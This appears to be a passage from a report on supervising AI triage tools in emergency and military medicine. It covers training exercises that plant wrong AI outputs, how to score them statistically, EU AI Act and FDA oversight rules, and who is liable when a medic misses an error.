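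There is less evidence for warnings that AI will weaken the thinking of ambulance and emergency staff. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces many of these warnings to opinion pieces and surveys. EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff, plausibly argues that crews who let software write their patient records will get less practice explaining their reasoning, but it offers no measurements.

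A decline in skill matters more in the field than in a clinic because equipment fails more often and help is further away. A tablet's battery can die in the cold, or an enemy can jam the link to its sensors. A medic who has triaged with the tablet for a year may then have to triage ten casualties without it, using skills that may have declined. A unit can prepare by running some exercises, such as every fourth one, without the tablet and by switching it off halfway through some of the others. Scores from the unaided exercises will also show whether skill is declining before the tablet fails in the field.

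### Where AI supervision could fit into existing training

Medics have to return for TCCC recertification, so a unit could add wrong AI outputs to the casualty scenarios it already runs. For civilian paramedics, CoAEMSP's *Simulation Guidelines and Recommendations* (2026) recommends building simulations into the curriculum at suitable points. CoAEMSP is the US body that reviews paramedic programmes for accreditation.

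CoAEMSP also notes that instructors can assess people more reliably in a simulation than in the field, because they control what happens, but that the result may be a less valid measure of real performance. One reason, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, is that a simulator can't fully reproduce the emotional pressure of a real emergency, although it can present rare ones on purpose. A medic who confidently overrides a tablet's advice in a classroom may hesitate when a comrade's life depends on the decision.

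Aviation is the usual model for regular practice of this kind. *Flight rules for clinical AI* reports that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and it proposes regular simulation training for clinicians and their AI tools. By comparison, eye surgeons' drills for a serious complication are often ad hoc. The pilots' requirement averages 16 hours a year, which would be a lot for an ambulance service to spend on training for one tablet. But several short exercises a year would give medics more chances to refresh a fading skill than one long course.

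### An exercise with ten casualties and two wrong outputs

In this example, a rocket has hit a warehouse. Ten actors play casualties lying in poor light, and one medic and one combat lifesaver have 20 minutes to treat them. A tablet proposes a triage category for each casualty and gives a short reason. The medic has to approve or change each category.

The instructors write all ten outputs in advance, eight right and two wrong. The trainees know that the tablet can be wrong but not how often. The instructors also move the errors to different casualties for each trainee and hold some runs with no errors, so that trainees don't learn to search for exactly two. An instructor gives the result of a check, such as feeling for a pulse or counting breaths, only when the trainee performs it.

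In the training exercise, the tablet puts a woman in the yellow triage category and lists the tourniquet on her left leg as working, but a small pump under her blanket keeps fake blood flowing from the wound. A medic who lifts the blanket can see the error, change her category to red and stop the bleeding.

In one training scenario, the AI makes an error that the medic cannot detect at first. The tablet ranks a man yellow and lists internal bleeding as unlikely. In the instructors' script he is bleeding internally, but his pulse, breathing and alertness are normal for the first ten minutes. After that he becomes confused and his pulse weakens. Because no examination could expose the error before then, the instructors don't count the medic's initial approval as a failure. They score whether the medic returns to him and changes the category once the signs appear. If a medic overrides the output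 early with no evidence, the instructors should discuss it as a lucky guess.

| Score | What the instructors record | Results of one imaginary trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, visible error | Whether the medic rejects the output, and on what evidence | Yes, after seeing the blood |
| Detection, hidden error | Whether the medic returns and changes the category after the signs appear | Yes, six minutes after they appeared |
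| False overrides | How many of the eight right outputs the medic rejects | 1 of 8, a yellow casualty moved to red |
| Time to treatment | Minutes from the start to effective treatment, for each urgent casualty | 5 minutes for the bleeding leg |

Each trainee also treats a similar set of ten casualties without the tablet, half of them before the run with it and half after. Without this comparison, the instructors can't tell whether the tablet caused a mistake or the trainee would have made it anyway. The run without the tablet also shows whether the trainee would have reached the bleeding leg in four minutes instead of five.

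The instructors reveal the answers as soon as the run ends. They also ask what the trainee checked and what the check showed, as Reichenbach and colleagues did after the wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed that diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. A trainee who lifted the blanket but doesn't remember any blood has the same problem. Telling that trainee to check more often won't help, but practice saying aloud what each check shows might.

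### Why two planted errors are too few

A trainee tested on two wrong outputs can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The table shows how often trainees with different true detection rates would get each score, assuming the two errors are equally hard to catch and catching one doesn't change the chance of catching the other.

| True detection rate | Catches neither | Catches one | Catches both |
|---|---|---|---|
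| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

In an exercise with two errors, a quarter of trainees who miss half of all errors would get a perfect score, and more than a third of good trainees would miss at least one. A score of two out of two is compatible with any true detection rate from 16% to 100% (95% confidence interval). The exercise is useful for practice, but the score is too imprecise to use for deciding who passes.

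The number of errors needed for a given precision is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the detection rate and m is the acceptable margin of error. For a rate near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 96. One trainee would need 48 runs, or 16 hours of exercises, and would probably learn the instructors' tricks long before the end.

A unit can instead combine the results of 48 trainees, which gives 96 planted errors in a single round. That estimates the group's average but doesn't identify the weak trainees. The two kinds of planted error also need separate figures, and with 48 of each, the margin of error grows to about 14 points. False overrides are easier to measure because the 48 runs also include 384 correct outputs. If the medics reject 10% of those, the margin is about three points, or somewhat more if a few trainees make most of the mistakes.

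Testing whether the training works takes more people. A unit could give one group several runs with planted errors and another group the same hours of ordinary casualty exercises, then test both on errors neither has seen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 90 planted errors in each group, or 45 medics with two errors each. The test should come some months after the training, because medics may not meet their first wrong output until well into a deployment.

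## What the law asks of the supervisor and who answers for a missed error

From December 2027, ambulance services in the European Union that use AI for triage will have to assign competent, trained people to oversee it. Results from exercises with planted errors would be good evidence that those people can do the job.

The law places few duties directly on the supervisor. The EU's AI Act places its oversight duties on the company that makes the AI and the organisation that uses it, and US device law mainly regulates the maker. But after a death, an inquiry may well begin with the medic, because the log shows that the medic gave approval.

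### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can fall into this class through Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. The relevant entry, as reproduced on the website SpringLex, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, as well as emergency patient triage systems. Software like the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen would therefore count, and so should a tablet that gives crash victims a triage category. The European Commission discusses the entry in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

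AI also counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that reads ultrasound isn't on the Annex III list but would probably qualify this way.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current rules on human oversight. The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The maker can build them into the system or specify them for the user organisation to carry out. Together they should enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

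| What the overseer must be able to do | What a medic in the field can do |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Learn the limits beforehand. A wrong category may appear without any sign of a malfunction |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember a warning, although a warning alone did little in the spacecraft experiments |
| Interpret the output correctly | Compare a triage category with the casualty's pulse and breathing. A forecast of hidden bleeding leaves little to compare |
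| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Change the category, if someone else can keep pressure on the wound |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | Switch off the tablet. Wrong categories may stay in the evacuation queue unless the maker has planned for this |

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. A maker could supply a manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, then argue that it has done enough even if medics miss most wrong categories. A regulator could reply that oversight isn't effective if it misses most errors. Technical standards might settle the question, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives this delay as one reason for the changes.

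The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require a second person's confirmation for triage, and a medic working alone could not get it.

### The power to override and the time to use it

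Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the AI must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers much of what van de Sande and colleagues say an overseer needs, but it doesn't mention time.

"Support" could include enough staff for someone to check the outputs. But the same article leaves the organisation free to decide how to use its own resources when it carries out the maker's oversight measures. A service could give a medic written authority to override every output and still send that medic alone to ten casualties, with too little time to use it. Only the service can provide that time, by sending another medic, or by asking for fewer approvals and choosing safe defaults for the outputs nobody has checked.

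Article 26 also requires the organisation to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the organisation controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This matters for tools like the Swedish one, which depends on what the ambulance crew types in. The organisation must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about them. A crew can't do this while the patient is unconscious.

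The July amendment weakened a separate training duty. The original Act required makers and user organisations to ensure that their staff had enough general knowledge of AI, known as AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The amended text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, keeps the stronger requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

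### When the EU duties begin

The oversight duties don't apply yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the software vendor RAYVN. A triage tablet could fall into both groups, so a cautious service would prepare for the earlier date.

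The amendment may also reduce what makers of some medical AI have to do. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission can limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for AI in some regulated products if product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, so a service would still have to assign competent overseers even if the maker's duties were reduced.

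### When US decision support counts as a medical device

US regulators deal with the shortage of time more directly, by asking whether clinicians can check the software at all. In December 2016, Congress changed the definition of a medical device so that some decision support escapes regulation as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the change. The software must meet four conditions:

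1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single blood pressure result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

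The fourth condition resembles having an expert in the loop. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by identifying the data the software needs, explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it, and alerting the user to missing or corrupted patient data.

However, FDA considers a professional unlikely to have enough time for this review in an emergency. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth condition and remains a medical device under FDA's oversight. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, because they can't adequately consider other information.

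The agency revised its 2022 guidance in January 2026, moving urgency from the third condition to the fourth. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that FDA's overall approach is unchanged and that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical".

In FDA's examples, software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain may escape enforcement, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury remains a device. Software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre also remains a device. An ambulance tool that chooses between a trauma centre and a local hospital seems very similar to the stroke software.

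FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records a public meeting in March at which officials added some flexibility. Use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and a prediction about the next 24 hours doesn't always fail the test. A language model can also pass if the professional can properly review the basis for its recommendations.

Applied to the kinds of tool described earlier, the conditions would probably work out as follows.

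| Tool | Medical device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound reader | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| Bleeding index, updated every minute | Yes | It analyses a pattern of repeated measurements |
| Triage category based on findings the medic types in | Yes | The medic has too little time to review the basis |
| Chatbot that helps a medic plan the next day's care from guidelines | Perhaps not | The medic may have time to read the sources |
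| The same chatbot advising a soldier with no medical training | Yes | The user isn't a health care professional |

Where clinicians have no time to check the software, FDA doesn't accept their presence as a reason to leave it unregulated. This reasoning conflicts with the common assumption that a clinician's approval makes software safe enough, and it is consistent with the experiments on time pressure. However, the guidance is FDA's interpretation and isn't legally binding.

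Regulating the AI as a medical device still doesn't give the medic more time. FDA can examine the maker's evidence before sale and require a warning label, but the warning may return part of the task to the medic. The warning on APPRAISE-HRI, for example, leaves the medic to decide how much weight to give a "level II" result.

### Military medical software

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. A triage tablet that an EU army buys only for combat medics therefore falls outside Articles 14 and 26.

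The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a maker sells the same tablet to an army and an ambulance service, the law still covers the ambulance service's use. It is less clear whether the law covers army medics' use of the tablet to treat civilians after a flood, because that purpose doesn't look exclusively military. An army that expects to do such work could avoid the question by following the civilian rules.

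Because of the exclusion, the Act's oversight duties don't apply where medics often have the least time and help. Other law still applies, including Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which forbids ranking the wounded by the side they fought for. But that article governs how medics treat people and doesn't require an override button or training in automation bias.

The US Army obtained FDA clearance for APPRAISE-HRI even though the app is only for military providers. This suggests that a military purpose doesn't automatically exempt medical software from FDA rules, but one clearance isn't enough to tell how the rules apply to every military tool. An army can also write its own conditions into the purchase contract, whatever the law requires. For instance, it could refuse to accept a triage tool until medics have caught an agreed share of its wrong outputs in an exercise.

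### One death and four parties

Suppose a coach overturns in an EU country after the AI Act's duties have begun to apply. A paramedic has seven casualties and a tablet that proposes triage categories. It ranks one man yellow and lists only a broken wrist. While pressing a dressing onto another passenger's neck, the paramedic sees that the man is awake and talking, and approves the category. He is bleeding into his abdomen and dies 25 minutes later. A review finds that the tablet should have ranked him red because his pulse had been rising for ten minutes.

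Liability law differs between countries. Bignami and colleagues report that current regulations don't clearly define whether the clinician, the institution or the developer is ultimately responsible when AI contributes to an error. The table therefore lists questions that a court or an inquiry could ask, without predicting the answers. The last column covers a changed version of the case, in which the tablet correctly ranks the man red and the paramedic overrides it and makes him yellow.

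| Party | She followed a wrong yellow label | She overrode a right red label |
|---|---|---|
| Medic | Would a competent paramedic with seven casualties have checked further? Did she have time to feel his pulse? | What did she find that justified a lower category? Did she record it? |
| Supervising physician | Why did the protocol let a yellow label delay an examination? Had earlier reviews found similar errors? | Did the protocol allow one person to lower a category? If she called for advice, what did the physician recommend? |
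| Ambulance service | Did it train her on this tool, send enough staff and act on earlier error reports? | Had it taught her that a casualty can look well early in internal bleeding? |
| Maker | Why did the software miss the rising pulse? Did the instructions warn about such errors? | Did the screen show why the man was red? Had frequent false alarms taught medics to ignore the tool? |

A court would probably compare the paramedic with a reasonably competent colleague who had the same training, information and workload. The tablet's yellow rating isn't a complete defence, because her role was to question it. The man's death doesn't prove that she was careless, though. The log shows that she approved the category, but it doesn't show that she had her hands on another patient's neck at the time.

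The physician's responsibility depends mostly on decisions made long before the crash. If the protocol required a second look at every yellow casualty within ten minutes, the physician had planned for this kind of error, and the service would have to explain why nobody was free to do the check.

The service also has duties after the death. The AI Act counts a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death as a serious incident. Once the service has identified such an incident, it must immediately inform the maker, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A careful service would also keep its logs for longer than six months, because the family could bring a claim after that.

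The maker might reply that the paramedic approved the category without following the instructions. That argument has limits because Article 14 requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that sells a tool for mass-casualty incidents should be able to foresee that medics will approve some outputs in a hurry.

Even a clear mistake may not lead to compensation, because the family may have to prove that it caused the death. Suppose the man had a 10% chance of survival with the yellow label and would have had a 40% chance with a red one. If the family must show that he would more likely than not have survived with a red label, they can't, although the error lowered his chance by 30 percentage points. They could if his chance with a red label had been 70%. Some courts also compensate people for a lost chance.

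The override puts the paramedic in a weaker position. The tablet was right, and the maker can point to a record of her rejecting its warning. She may still have acted reasonably if the man's pulse and blood pressure were normal when she examined him, so a short note of her findings could matter a great deal. The service can reduce her legal risk by requiring a second opinion before anyone lowers a category, as long as it also provides someone to give one.

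An override in the other direction can be just as harmful and much harder to trace. If the paramedic wrongly moves a yellow casualty up to red, another patient may wait longer and die. That patient's family may never learn about the override, because the log entry is for someone else. Investigators would need a record of the whole queue to connect the override to the death.

The AI Act's duties would not apply to an army medic, and a military inquiry might examine a missed error instead of a civil court. Some countries also restrict legal claims over what happens in combat.

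### Whether a named supervisor improves safety or takes the blame

Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The idea comes from engineering and appeals to developers and regulators because it promises safety while allowing faster deployment. Toro-Tobon also points out that many risk scores in emergency departments are local products that no regulator has reviewed, and that doctors use general-purpose language models that are often unregulated. The clinician may be the only safeguard when using such tools.

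Naming a supervisor can also make others less careful. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a commentator who complains that people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. A maker that expects medics to catch the AI's errors has less reason to fix them, and a service that expects the same may buy a weaker tool.

Supporters of human oversight reply that somebody has to be able to stop a harmful decision. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, defend keeping a human in the loop for high-stakes uses such as diagnosis and triage, to protect against automation bias and unexpected behaviour by the model. They accept that people can't check every output and want the amount of oversight to match the possible harm. Gauss and co-workers, whose work Bignami and colleagues summarise in their trauma review, also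 want clinicians to keep the final decision, along with independent testing of the software and rules that clarify each party's responsibility.

A named supervisor can help the patient too. If a family asks why nobody examined the man with the broken wrist, a service with a clear role description can't say that "the system" decided. Article 26 also gives the supervisor a reason to ask the service for training, authority and support, which would be harder to demand if nobody had the job.

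The AI Act's text gives only limited support to the charge that the law shifts blame onto clinicians. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on the maker and the service, and an employed medic is normally neither. The charge better describes what may happen after a death, when the medic's approval is easier to find than the maker's design decisions.

Another proposal would make institutions responsible for oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a suggestion by a researcher named Green that institutions should have to justify and evaluate their use of an AI system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. For example, an ambulance service might have to publish how many of an AI tool's errors its medics catch before a public health board lets it keep using the tool. This could expose a weak safeguard before anyone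 dies, but it wouldn't help a paramedic at the scene decide whether a patient is bleeding.

None of the experiments described earlier tested whether medics catch more errors when they are named as the responsible supervisor. Responsibility is unlikely to help with errors they have no means of detecting. A fair role description would therefore list the outputs a medic can't check at the scene, such as a forecast of hidden bleeding, and make the service and the maker responsible for them.
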